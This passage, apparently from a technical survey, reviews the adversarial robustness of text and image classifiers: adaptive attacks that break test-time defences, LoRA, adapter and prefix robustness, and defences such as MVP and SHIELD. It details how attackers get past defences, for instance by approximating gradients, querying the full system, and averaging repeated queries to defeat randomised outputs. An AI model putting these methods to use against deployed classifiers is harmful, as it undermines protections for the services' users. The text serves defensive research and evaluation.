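Yang and Liu's method builds on closed-loop control, a defence for image classifiers that Chen, Li and Zhang published in 2021. Both use the same kind of subspaces and gradient steps, but closed-loop control adds a correction $u_i$ directly to the output of each layer $i$, while Yang and Liu's method corrects the outputs through a prefix.

Chen, Li and Zhang reported 50% accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. They built the attack against the undefended network. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to steer the corrections towards zero and because the gradient of an optimisation process is too difficult to calculate.

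Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, rejected both arguments. The defence can fail even when the corrections are not zero, and an attacker can approximate the gradient. If $u^*(x)$ stands for the tuned corrections for image $x$, the exact gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u^*}$$

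The second term is difficult to compute because it describes how the outcome of the tuning changes with the image, so the attack drops it. At each step, the attacker runs the defence on the current image to get $u^*$, treats $u^*$ as a constant, computes the first term in a single backward pass and uses it to change the image.

Croce and colleagues trained their own small network, which had 89.1% clean accuracy, because no trained model was available. A transferred attack reduced accuracy to 34.5% with the defence and 0% without it. An otherwise identical 20-step attack that used the approximate gradient reduced the defence's accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of projected gradient descent reduced it to 5.6%.

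The reproduction may have reached 34.5% instead of 50% because some of the original settings were undocumented. That can't explain the fall to 5.6% under the adaptive attack, since the defended system was the same throughout. The adaptive attack removed 84% of the gain. If it removed the same share of the second prefix's gain under PWWS on SST-2, accuracy would be about 22%, less than half of what adversarial fine-tuning achieves. This figure illustrates the stakes but isn't a forecast, because text attacks work differently.

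### The other eight image defences

Closed-loop control was one of nine defences that Croce and colleagues retested. All nine do extra computation for each image, and the attacker knew how each one worked and had all its weights. The images come from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, except in the test of closed-loop control. The last three columns give accuracy under attack in per cent.

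| What the defence adjusts for each image | Inference time | Model without the defence | Originally reported | Tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, towards a subspace (closed-loop control) | 59× | 0.0 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Image, until two altered copies give similar outputs | 518× | 0.0 | 51.02 | 3.7 |
| Image, using a generative model to remove noise | 176× | 0.0 | 69.71 | 33.7 |
| Image, in one step, until a discriminator rates it clean | 4× | 7.7 | 65.07 | 12.6 |
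| Image, until a separate detector rates it clean | 40× | 49.3 | 52.65 | 43.8 |
| Activations, through a differential equation | 2× | 53.9 | 57.76 | 52.2 |
| Image, to make its features consistent across altered views | 407× | 59.4 | 63.83 | 58.4 |
| Image, to lower confidence in the first prediction | 46× | 63.0 | 65.70 | 61.0 |
| Image, to raise confidence in the first prediction | 8× | 66.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

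The defences in the last five rows were applied to models that were already robust. Four of them made the model less robust, and the fifth made no difference. Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the nine significantly improves on static defences, which compute the same function for every input.

The first four rows are closer to Yang and Liu's situation, since an ordinary prefix is not robust. All four defences produced some gain. The generative model gained 33.7 points, which is substantial but well short of what adversarial training achieves on these images, and inference took 176 times as long.

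Several of the mistakes in the original tests could easily occur with text. AutoAttack, a popular suite of image attacks, returns the unaltered image whenever it fails to fool the model. If researchers run it against an already robust model and transfer the results, most of the "attacked" images are clean. It also stops once the model is wrong, without making the wrong answer more confident. With the differential-equation defence, accuracy was 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack and 52.2% on images chosen to maximise the undefended model's loss. The text attack PWWS also stops when the label flips, so it too leaves wrong answers less confident than they could be.

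The defence that raises the model's confidence in its own prediction failed because it doesn't change the prediction. It only hid the small changes in confidence that many attacks rely on. An attack that used only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries per image, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

To save time against the defence that lowers confidence, the attackers built their images against a version with 5 tuning steps, then tried them on the full version with 20. Accuracy was 65.9% on images built against the undefended model and 61.1% on those built against the 5-step version, so an attacker may not need to run the whole defence at every step of the attack.

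### From pixels to words

Image attacks can change every pixel by a tiny amount, but a text attacker has to choose from a limited set of words. If a word has five synonyms and none of them moves the activations in a direction that helps the attacker, the attacker can't use gradients to create one that does. An adaptive attack might therefore regain less of its lost success on text than it did on images. Short texts leave the attacker especially few options.

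On the other hand, the difficulty that Chen, Li and Zhang relied on barely applies to attacks like PWWS, which need only output probabilities. The attacker can send each altered text to the complete system and read the probabilities it returns, without differentiating through the tuning. Any substitution that the second prefix repairs then scores poorly in the search, so the attack tries others.

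Each of those queries requires the inner optimisation, but the attack is still feasible. At about 120 PWWS queries per sentence, attacking the whole SST-2 test set would take about two GPU hours, compared with 36 minutes without the second prefix. Attacking the whole AG's News test set, with 53 words per item, would take about 34 hours, and a sample of 1,000 items would take about four and a half.

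These estimates assume that the attacker can process many altered copies at once. Each copy needs its own second prefix, because sharing one would change the defence. Copies in the same GPU batch can have different prefixes, because a prefix is a set of stored activations.

Who has to run this computation depends on the attacker's access. Croce and colleagues suggest that the heavy computation of test-time defences could become an advantage if it forces the attacker to compute even more than the defender. That may work against someone running a copy of the system. But when an attacker queries a public service, the defender runs the tuning for each of the 120 queries. Limiting queries would then protect the system more than the added computation does.

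When the system tunes one prefix for a batch of several texts, its answer to a query also depends on the other texts in the batch. An attacker who controls only one text therefore gets noisy feedback. An attacker who sends many texts at once may control the whole batch and choose the other texts to steer the tuning in a harmful direction. Tuning on each text alone, with the training mean subtracted, removes both effects and would be the cleanest version on which to test attacks.

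### A fixed projection instead of tuning

Croce and colleagues still think test-time defences are promising, since a system that can adapt to each input has more freedom than a static one. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) accept the criticism of the existing methods and remove the optimisation. They keep the idea of projecting activations onto a subspace, but apply it once, after training, to the last layer's weights.

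Their method first finds the principal directions $u_i$ of the last hidden layer's activations on the training data, along with the average squared size $\lambda_i$ of the activations in each direction. For each class $c$, with output weights $\beta_c$, it then gives every direction the score

$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i \, (\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$$

and keeps those with the highest scores. Yang and Liu choose directions only by how much the activations vary. This score also takes into account how much the classifier uses each direction. If the columns of $\tilde{U}$ are the chosen directions, the new output weights are $\tilde{U}\tilde{U}^\top \beta$.

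In the toy model, the classifier compares the activation's two numbers, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. The direction along the line, $(0.8, 0.6)$, has $\lambda = 25$ and a score of $25 \times 0.2^2 = 1.00$. The direction across it, $(-0.6, 0.8)$, has $\lambda = 0.25$ and a score of $0.25 \times 1.4^2 = 0.49$. Keeping only the first direction changes the weights to $(0.16, 0.12)$. An attacker then has to move the activation $(4, 3)$ by 5 to flip the answer, compared with 2.69 under five tuning steps and 0.71 with no defence. The projection adds nothing to inference time.

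The toy example may make the defense look better than it is in practice, because its attacker moves the activation directly. A real attacker changes the input, and the earlier layers determine how far that moves the activation. Singh and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, their projection gives the best lower bound on a measure of robustness. But the bound gets worse as the earlier layers become more sensitive, and changing the last layer doesn't reduce that sensitivity.

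They report consistent gains on four image datasets under both adaptive and transferred attacks. Because the defended model is an ordinary network with different output weights, standard attacks can use its exact gradient, so these gains are easier to trust than those in the table above. The results support using subspaces, but the method does not tune for each input. For GPT-2, the equivalent would be a fixed projection at the answer position, which would take little compute to compare with the second prefix.

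### What a fair test on text would take

No one appears to have published a test of the second prefix against attacks on the complete system. Some later work on repairing text also lacks such a test. McDermott and colleagues, for instance, attacked only the undefended classifier.

Most of Croce and colleagues' checklist for image defences also applies to text. A first step is to transfer stronger attacks, by letting PWWS and TextBugger continue after the label flips until they reach a fixed limit on changed words. The next is to run both attacks directly on the complete system, tuning a new second prefix for every query. Neither approach is always stronger, so a text should count as correctly classified only if the system withstands both.

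Triggers need a separate search, which could follow the attack on closed-loop control. The attacker tunes the second prefix for the current trigger, then holds that prefix fixed and uses the gradient to pick promising replacement tokens. They then try these tokens with tuning switched back on, keep the most damaging one and repeat. The search should use development data, not the test set.

The evaluation should run the same attacks on the baselines, with the same number of queries. The most informative baselines would be the adversarially fine-tuned GPT-2 and the adversarial prefix stopped after 20 epochs, since neither adds inference time. Even a slightly stronger attack could erase the second prefix's narrow lead over adversarial fine-tuning under PWWS. Its lead under triggers is far larger, but finding out how much of that lead is real would require a new trigger search.

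## Adversarial training of LoRA, adapters and biases

LoRA matrices, adapters and bias terms don't change once training ends, so training them adversarially adds nothing to inference time, and an attacker can search for errors directly on the finished model. Cohen and colleagues trained all three adversarially in SDBN, a method for classifiers that learn from a few hundred or a few thousand examples and must handle typos, missing words and other everyday noise.

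### One very small step

SDBN takes one adversarial step per batch. It computes the loss on the clean text, finds the gradient $g$ with respect to the embeddings $e$, and moves the embeddings by

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The sign function turns each entry of $g$ into $+1$ or $-1$, so every coordinate moves by the same amount, $\epsilon = 0.0001$, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss at the new point is no higher than before, the method divides $\epsilon$ by ten and tries again. It then updates only the small trainable part of the model to lower the loss at $e + \delta$.

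This is a tiny step. A token in BERT base has 768 coordinates, so its embedding moves a distance of $0.0001 \times \sqrt{768}$, or about 0.003. Yang and Liu's word-level perturbations could move a token by 5, although GPT-2's embeddings differ in scale. The step can still matter because all the coordinates push the same way. To a first approximation,

$$L(e + \delta) \approx L(e) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

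and a 20-token sentence has 15,360 terms in that sum. If the entries of $g$ are all about the same size, a perturbation with random signs typically changes the loss by only 1/124 as much ($\sqrt{15{,}360} \approx 124$), and lowers it as often as it raises it. Cohen and colleagues use an argument of this kind to explain why SDBN beat NEFTune, a 2023 method that adds random noise to the embeddings. Random noise did much better in Chen and colleagues' experiments with prompt vectors, where it supplied most of the gain on clean text.

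SDBN's results depend heavily on the step size $\epsilon$. With BERT, LoRA and 1,000 training examples from Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, ordinary training reached 66.4% accuracy on clean text. SDBN reached 72.9% with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, but 67.4% with 0.00001, 63.0% with 0.001 and 4.4% with 0.01. Cohen and colleagues report the same 72.9% as their main result for this setting, which suggests that they chose $\epsilon$ on the test set. If so, the gain on Banking77 is somewhat inflated.

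Perturbing the activations inside the network reduced accuracy to between 6% and 7%. But perturbing the embeddings gave only 57.6% in the same comparison, worse than ordinary LoRA. The settings were probably poor, so the comparison is weak evidence about where perturbations work best.

### Why a missing letter is harder than a missing word

The tokeniser has a single token for "card" but none for "crd", so it splits the misspelling into "c" and "rd". A typo in "reactivate" produces three tokens, "react", "via" and "te". The fragments' embeddings can be far from that of the original word, and every later token moves one or more places to the right. Like GPT-2's adversarial training, SDBN only shifts the embeddings of existing tokens, so it cannot turn one token into two, however large the perturbation.

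Cohen and colleagues argue that, unlike these edits, most changes to whole words stay within the region that training covers. This can't be literally true, because that region is a box that extends 0.0001 in each direction. Replacing "purchase" with "buy" changes most coordinates by far more than that, and deleting a word changes the number of tokens, just as splitting one does. SDBN still improved accuracy on sentences with replaced or deleted words, so the benefit must come from something more general, such as a smoother loss or faster learning.

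For typos they offer a variant, SDBN-h, which trains on real misspellings. It picks one of seven kinds of edit at random, such as deleting a letter, swapping two neighbours or substituting a Cyrillic look-alike, and applies it at every position in the text. From the resulting set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ it selects

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in \mathcal{C}(x)} \; \langle g, E(z) - E(x) \rangle$$

where $E$ gives the embeddings. This is the misspelling that should raise the loss most if the loss were a straight line in the direction of the change. The gradient is already available from the clean text, so ranking the candidates doesn't require running the model on each one. SDBN-h uses misspellings for part of each batch and ordinary SDBN for the rest.

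Cohen and colleagues tested it on BLESS, where the model must name the relation between two words. They used LoRA to train DeBERTa-v3, a newer model of the same general type as BERT, on 1,000 clean examples. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 89.81 | 60.67 | 56.82 | 68.51 |
| SDBN | 89.83 | 60.84 | 57.22 | 68.66 |
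| SDBN-h | 89.61 | 65.14 | 62.80 | 72.54 |

SDBN-h raised accuracy on misspelt words by 4 to 6 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, while basic SDBN had almost no effect. However, SDBN-h was also trained on all three types of edit used in the test, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on randomly chosen misspellings. The gain may therefore come from training on typos in general rather than on the ones the gradient selects. That selection may also be unreliable, because the linear approximation is accurate only close to the original text, and these edits are far from it.

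### Variants written by a language model

Basic SDBN was less effective for models that generate text, so Cohen and colleagues designed SDBN-p for them. GPT-5.2 writes 5 or 10 altered versions of each training example, with typos, paraphrases and changes of style that should not change the correct answer. At each step, the model being trained computes its loss on every version and trains on the one with the highest loss. This method avoids the linear approximation but requires a forward pass for each version.

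The results below are for question answering with LoRA and 200 training examples. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference, and F1 measures word overlap with the reference.

| Model and test | Noise | Ordinary LoRA | SDBN-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SQuAD (exact match) | None | 58.0 | 72.8 |
| | Keyboard typo | 47.4 | 69.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, SQuAD (exact match) | None | 58.9 | 59.8 |
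| | Words swapped | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, TweetQA (F1) | None | 68.1 | 80.8 |
| | Letter deleted | 51.6 | 65.6 |

The large gains on clean text suggest that much of the benefit comes from extra training data. On TweetQA, GPT-5.2 wrote ten new versions of each of the 200 examples in each of 16 epochs, or 32,000 in total. Training on a randomly chosen version instead of the hardest one would show how much the adversarial selection adds. Qwen's results are the most encouraging for robustness, since a typo reduced its score by 3.8 points after SDBN-p, compared with 10.6 after ordinary training.

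### The gains shrink as data grows

With BERT, the benefit of basic SDBN depends mainly on the amount of training data. The table shows accuracy on clean Banking77 questions with ordinary training and with SDBN.

| Share of training data | LoRA | Adapters | Bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.29 → 43.30 | 58.69 → 63.70 | 44.30 → 48.21 |
| 10% | 66.42 → 72.86 | 78.26 → 80.48 | 67.45 → 70.08 |
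| 20% | 82.47 → 84.81 | 86.18 → 87.20 | 79.59 → 81.61 |
| 50% | 89.05 → 89.92 | 90.58 → 91.41 | 87.67 → 88.39 |
| 100% | 91.56 → 91.77 | 92.82 → 93.29 | 90.67 → 90.66 |

LoRA gained 7.0 points with 5% of the data but only 0.2 with all of it. Doubling the data from 5% to 10% raised its accuracy by 30 points, so labeling another 500 questions is the better first step where possible.

Cohen and colleagues also compared SDBN's effect on the lighter methods with its effect on full fine-tuning. They used DeBERTa-v3 and a small subset of Banking77, and altered the test questions by replacing, deleting or swapping words. These figures are percentage-point gains over ordinary training.

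| Method | Clean | Replace | Delete | Swap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Bias terms | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| Adapters | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

They suggest that training few parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused, while full fine-tuning overfits to the adversarial examples. I doubt this is the main reason, because every method gained more on clean text than on noisy text. For LoRA, the gap between clean and noisy accuracy widened by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The models mostly got better at sorting bank questions in general, which also improved their accuracy on noisy questions.

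A simpler explanation is that the lighter methods had not finished learning. With 500 examples and batches of 32, an epoch has only 16 updates, and 23 epochs have fewer than 400. Yang and Liu found that adversarial training lowered a prefix's training loss faster per epoch, and it may do the same for these methods. Full fine-tuning would then have little to gain because it already learns quickly. Training the ordinary LoRA model for longer, or at a higher learning rate, would test this. The comparison also reports only gains, not accuracies, so full fine-tuning may have been more accurate than LoRA both before and after SDBN.

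### Time and memory

SDBN is a one-step method, so it needs twice as many passes as ordinary training, but Cohen and colleagues found that it took less than twice as long on an NVIDIA H200 GPU with batches of 32 Banking77 questions. QLoRA is LoRA applied to a model whose frozen weights are stored at lower precision.

| Milliseconds per batch | LoRA | QLoRA | Bias terms | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
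| Ordinary | 116 | 149 | 93 | 96 |
| SDBN | 163 | 190 | 123 | 131 |
| SDBN-h | 171 | 207 | 140 | 150 |
| SDBN-p | 212 | 248 | 172 | 179 |

Basic SDBN took 1.27 to 1.40 times as long as ordinary training. For LoRA, the second round of passes added 47 milliseconds, so about 69 of the original 116 milliseconds must have gone on work that isn't repeated. On a larger model, where the passes take up most of the time, the ratio would probably be closer to 2, still far below the factor of 11 for ten-step perturbations. Peak memory rose at most from 68.6 to 68.7 GiB. The SDBN-p times exclude writing the variants, which GPT-5.2 does separately.

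### Random noise is not an attacker

All of these noise tests change the text at random instead of searching for a change that makes the model fail, so they can greatly overstate accuracy under attack. Suppose a question has 40 letters and deleting either of two particular letters makes the model's answer wrong. A random deletion then causes an error 5% of the time, but an attacker who tries all 40 deletions always succeeds. If better training leaves only one harmful deletion, accuracy under random deletions rises from 95% to 97.5%, while accuracy under attack stays at zero.

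SDBN's gains therefore show how it handles careless typing but provide very little evidence about its worst-case robustness. A user could run PWWS or TextBugger on the trained classifiers without adapting the attacks, since these models do no extra computation at test time. I expect at most a small improvement from basic SDBN, because its perturbations are very small and even much larger ones left an adversarially trained GPT-2 prefix at about 30% under PWWS.

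For the detailed noise tests, Cohen and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and left the best and worst runs out of the reported results. This doesn't obviously favour SDBN, but it makes the results look more stable than they were. A user training on so little data would want to know about occasional failed runs.

### Other ways to make LoRA robust

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, train LoRA for summarisation and compare a model's outputs on clean and altered prompts. They split each output into segments, match the segments across outputs and penalise those whose meaning has changed most. An average over the whole text would hide an error such as one crucial wrong number in an otherwise almost unchanged summary. They report better robustness to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, with competitive results on clean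 text.

They also penalise large LoRA updates. If an altered prompt changes a layer's input from $h$ to $h + p$, the adapted layer computes

$$(W_0 + BA)(h + p) = (W_0 + BA)h + W_0 p + BAp$$

The frozen weights turn the disturbance $p$ into $W_0 p$, and the LoRA matrices add $BAp$. The penalty keeps $BA$ small, which prevents it from amplifying the disturbance. But $BA$ can also counteract $W_0 p$ if training gives it the right values, and a matrix of rank 4 can do so in up to four independent directions. The penalty limits this useful effect too.

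*Improving Text Processing via Adversarial Low-Rank Adaptation* perturbs the LoRA parameters instead of the embeddings, then trains the model to perform well despite the perturbation. The goal is stable performance on a task's data rather than resistance to altered text.

### Is it safer to train fewer parameters?

If freezing most of a model made it more robust by itself, a defender would get some protection without adding a defense. Cohen and colleagues cite Ajinkya More's 2025 master's thesis at Purdue University as finding that models tuned with methods like LoRA withstand noise and adversarial attacks better than fully fine-tuned models, but they give no figures from it. Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu (2022), in *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data*, found prefix-tuning less robust than full fine-tuning.

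The two findings are compatible because Balakrishnan and colleagues put the noise in the training data. They corrupted the training and validation sentences of a financial news dataset and tested the models on clean sentences, reasoning that a company can clean a small test set by hand but not a large training set. Their experiment measures how well a method learns from bad data, whereas an attack alters the inputs to a finished model that was trained on clean data. The methods also differ, since one work tested prefixes and the other is cited for LoRA.

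The differences were also small. With half the words in each training sentence corrupted, BERT's average F1 score over five runs was as follows.

| Corruption of training data | Prefix-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.48 |
| Keyboard typos | 80.57 | 82.00 |
| Random characters inserted | 80.84 | 81.97 |
| Words deleted | 81.98 | 82.50 |
| Letters replaced by look-alike digits | 75.77 | 77.49 |
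| Words replaced by antonyms (all that have one) | 64.05 | 62.23 |

Full fine-tuning outperformed prefix-tuning by 0.5 to 1.7 points except with antonyms. Its lead under keyboard typos could easily be chance, because prefix-tuning's results varied more between runs there (a variance of 5.66, compared with 1.15). Replacing "decreased" with "increased" while keeping the label teaches the model something false, and fully fine-tuned models learned it more thoroughly. More trainable parameters let a model fit its training data more closely, which helps it learn to read misspellings but hurts when the data is misleading.

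Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Look Within or Look Beyond?* that full fine-tuning is more robust to inputs altered at test time. They trained RoBERTa on clean data and tested it on AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of adversarial versions of six GLUE test sets. The table gives their average accuracies with and without RTE, one of the six test sets.

| Method | Base, all six | Base, without RTE | Large, all six | Large, without RTE |
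|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 36.58 | 35.5 | 55.44 | 52.7 |
| LoRA | 30.89 | 32.6 | 53.96 | 52.7 |
| Prefix-tuning | 34.66 | 36.4 | 55.31 | 53.0 |
| Bias terms only | 28.21 | 27.9 | 52.02 | 48.8 |

Full fine-tuning has the highest average for both model sizes, but its lead over prefix-tuning comes entirely from RTE. Without RTE, prefix-tuning is slightly ahead, and LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the large model. Training only the bias terms is the one method that looks consistently worse.

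With RoBERTa large, full fine-tuning scored 1.6 F1 points higher than LoRA on Adversarial SQuAD, a set of reading questions altered to mislead the model. Both methods scored 9.39 points lower there than on the original questions, so full fine-tuning was more accurate overall but no more robust to the alterations.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect less robustness when fewer parameters are trained. Full fine-tuning can reach a point where the loss is flat in every direction, so a small disturbance raises it only slightly. A method that trains few parameters can flatten the loss only in the directions it controls. Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss $(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2$. Full training reaches $(1, 1)$, where moving $\theta_2$ by 0.1 either way raises the loss from 0 to 0.01. If $\theta_2$ is frozen at 0, training stops at $(1, 0)$ with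 a loss of 1, and moving $\theta_2$ to $-0.1$ raises the loss by 0.21.

But moving $\theta_2$ to $+0.1$ lowers the loss to 0.81, so the disturbance can help as well as harm. The argument is also about changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the text. Even if a model's loss is flat around its weights, its output may still change sharply when a word is changed.

AdvGLUE uses the same texts for every model, so its attacks are transferred rather than tailored to the model being tested. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) attacks several language models with and without LoRA, and finds that LoRA has no effect on the attack success rate or the share of words replaced. On SST-2, PWWS succeeded against 82% of the sentences classified correctly with Yang and Liu's ordinary prefix, and against 74% of those classified correctly by the fully fine-tuned GPT-2.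 Under attacks tailored to each model, LoRA therefore appears to make no difference to robustness, and a prefix appears somewhat less robust than full fine-tuning, although each conclusion rests on a single paper.

Differences this small could also come from the learning rate. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million weights to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds per method. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning of an encoder (a model that reads text in both directions) scored 84.6% on clean test data and LoRA 82.6%. After the same search for the best learning rate for each method, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which are equivalent by their test. Full fine-tuning's initial lead therefore came mostly from a learning rate that was too high for LoRA.

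They also tested the models on altered and unfamiliar text, using the conventional rates. Neither method was reliably better at handling prompts written in capitals. Capitals increased full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder by 4.2 points, but on a decoder, which reads from left to right like GPT-2, they moved LoRA from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead.

Alderete and colleagues trained some decoders to follow each verdict with a one-sentence reason. This made more difference to accuracy than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On a set of prompts that includes adversarial jailbreaks, it raised LoRA's accuracy from 55.7% to 69.0% and full fine-tuning's from 57.7% to 68.7%. The reason comes after the verdict and cannot influence it at test time, so the improvement must come from training. The jailbreaks were written in advance, and an attacker who searched for failures of these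 particular models would probably succeed more often.

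## Changing the output layer or adding a small module

The way a classifier turns its activations into a label also affects how easily an attacker can fool it. Changing that last step, or adding a small module to a trained model, can improve robustness with little or no adversarial training. The main examples date from 2020 to 2024 and mostly use BERT and RoBERTa, whose base versions have little more than 100 million weights.

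### Filling in a blank

To turn BERT or RoBERTa into a classifier, developers usually add a new output layer with random starting weights and fine-tune the whole model. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, instead keep the pretrained output layer, which predicts missing words. Their method, MVP, adds a short template with a blank to the input, such as "the movie is ___" at the end of a review. The model scores one word per class for the blank, averages the scores over four templates and picks the class with the highest average. Fine-tuning still updates all the weights, but it doesn't need adversarial examples.

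They attacked RoBERTa base with TextFooler, BERT-Attack (which uses BERT to suggest replacement words), a misspelling attack and a version of TextBugger that only swaps words. BoolQ, one of the datasets, contains yes/no questions about short passages. The last column below averages accuracy over all four attacks and three datasets.

| Training | SST-2: clean / TextFooler | AG's News: clean / TextFooler | BoolQ: clean / TextFooler | Average under attack |
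|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 / 40.2 | 94.5 / 42.9 | 80.6 / 28.2 | 53.3 |
| Standard, one-step perturbations | 93.6 / 44.0 | 94.4 / 47.7 | 78.9 / 39.0 | 58.1 |
| FreeLB++, ten steps | 94.0 / 43.4 | 94.4 / 46.9 | 80.6 / 37.2 | 58.0 |
| MVP | 93.9 / 46.9 | 94.3 / 51.5 | 82.0 / 42.9 | 61.4 |
| MVP, one-step perturbations | 93.8 / 53.8 | 94.4 / 62.7 | 81.1 / 52.2 | 67.7 |

Under attack, MVP is about 8 points more accurate than standard fine-tuning and about 3.5 points more accurate than earlier adversarial training methods, with no real loss of clean accuracy. Adding one-step perturbations raises accuracy under attack by another 6 points.

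Raman and colleagues report that MVP takes twice the computation of standard training, compared with 5 to 10 times for the earlier defences. They give no figure for MVP with perturbations, but about four times standard training is a reasonable estimate, since one-step training roughly doubles the work. At test time, classifying 2,000 reviews one by one took 23.3 seconds with the standard model and 35.7 with MVP's four templates. The difference would probably be larger on a busy server, because each template needs its own forward pass.

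The accuracies under attack look high partly because the attacker could change only 10% of the words, or 30% on AG's News. The 10% limit allows one or two changes in an average SST-2 sentence of 19 words. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) kept TextFooler's default settings in *PlugAT* and measured 4.9% accuracy under attack for an ordinary BERT on SST-2, compared with the 38.3% that Raman and colleagues measured.

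Some of the attacks changed the correct answer. Raman and colleagues showed graduate students BoolQ texts that had fooled the adversarially trained MVP model. The students answered correctly for 74% of these texts and 85% of unaltered ones. A classifier therefore can't be expected to be as accurate on the attacked texts as on unaltered ones.

### Is the random layer to blame?

One explanation for MVP's advantage is that a randomly initialised layer sends misleading error signals into the model early in fine-tuning, which distorts what it learned in pretraining. RoBERTa's standard output layer includes a randomly initialised 768 by 768 weight matrix. Raman and colleagues removed this matrix and kept only the small final layer. They also tried fitting the final layer before fine-tuning the rest. The figures are accuracies under TextFooler.

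| Output layer | BoolQ | AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Without the random matrix | 37.4 | 46.7 |
| Without the matrix, final layer fitted first | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| MVP, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| MVP, four templates | 42.9 | 51.4 |
| MVP, four templates, unrelated answer words | 42.1 | 50.3 |

On BoolQ, deleting the matrix helped slightly more than switching to MVP with one template. On AG's News, it gave about two thirds of the gain from MVP with one template. Averaging MVP over four templates instead of one added another 7.0 points on BoolQ and 2.8 on AG's News. A developer who doesn't want to use prompts can therefore get much of the benefit by deleting one matrix, which adds no overhead.

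The matrix can't fully explain MVP's advantage, because BERT's standard output layer doesn't have one in these experiments and MVP still raised BERT's average accuracy under attack by 6.3 points. Raman and colleagues suggest that MVP also helps because it has the model fill in blanks, as it did in pretraining. In support, they show that MVP loses its advantage on a RoBERTa with no pretraining, scoring 11.7% on BoolQ compared with 14.8% for the standard layer. But a model without pretraining also has no learned features for a random layer to distort, so this test cannot separate the two explanations.

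The choice of answer words hardly matters, since fine-tuning can teach the model to associate any word with a class. Using "jack" and "john" for true and false lowered the BoolQ score by less than a point.

MVP helped GPT-2 less. On AG's News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 27.6% to 31.4%, while one-step adversarial training of the standard model reached 39.6%. Having a model answer by predicting a word is not enough to protect it, since Yang and Liu's prefix-tuned GPT-2 also works this way and PWWS fools it easily.

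### Randomly weighted experts

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, leave the model frozen and retrain only its last layer, as five small networks called experts. Like Bao and colleagues' ADFAR, SHIELD makes the model's scores vary between queries, in this case by changing how much each expert counts:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j w_j \tilde{y}_j, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{w + g}{\tau}\right)$$

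Here $\tilde{y}_j$ contains expert $j$'s scores for the labels, and $w_j$ is a learned estimate of how well that expert suits the text. The model draws new noise $g$ from a Gumbel distribution for each query. A small temperature $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight $\alpha$ to a single expert. Training also makes the experts' gradients more different, so that the experts react to different words. If two altered texts get different scores, the attacker can't easily tell whether the change of word or the change of expert caused the difference.

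The table shows results before and after adding SHIELD, with accuracy under attack averaged over 14 attacks. The clean figures are F1 scores.

| Data | BERT, clean | BERT, under attack | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84 → 86 | 27 → 36 | 88 → 88 | 27 → 46 |
| Hate speech | 90 → 90 | 41 → 51 | 89 → 89 | 40 → 49 |
| Clickbait headlines | 100 → 99 | 65 → 88 | 100 → 99 | 68 → 90 |

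SHIELD adds about 8% to BERT's parameters and trains only the added ones. Under three of the strongest attacks, RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 62% with SHIELD, 44% with one-step adversarial training and 21% with no defence. Le and colleagues chose $\tau$ on validation data attacked with two of those three, which gave SHIELD a small advantage.

SCPN, a paraphrasing attack, is the only one of the 14 attacks that doesn't search by repeatedly replacing words or characters. Across the six combinations in the table, SHIELD gained about 2 points against SCPN, compared with an average of about 16 across all 14. This suggests that SHIELD mostly disrupts the attacker's search and does little to make the classifier less sensitive to altered text.

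An attacker could respond by sending each text many times and averaging the scores. Suppose one substitution lowers the correct label's probability by 0.10 and another by 0.06, and the noise in each reply has a standard deviation of 0.08. With one query each, the attacker identifies the better substitution 64% of the time. With 25 queries each, this rises to 96%. The PWWS attack on a 20-word sentence would then need about 3,000 queries instead of 120, which is an obstacle only if the service limits queries.

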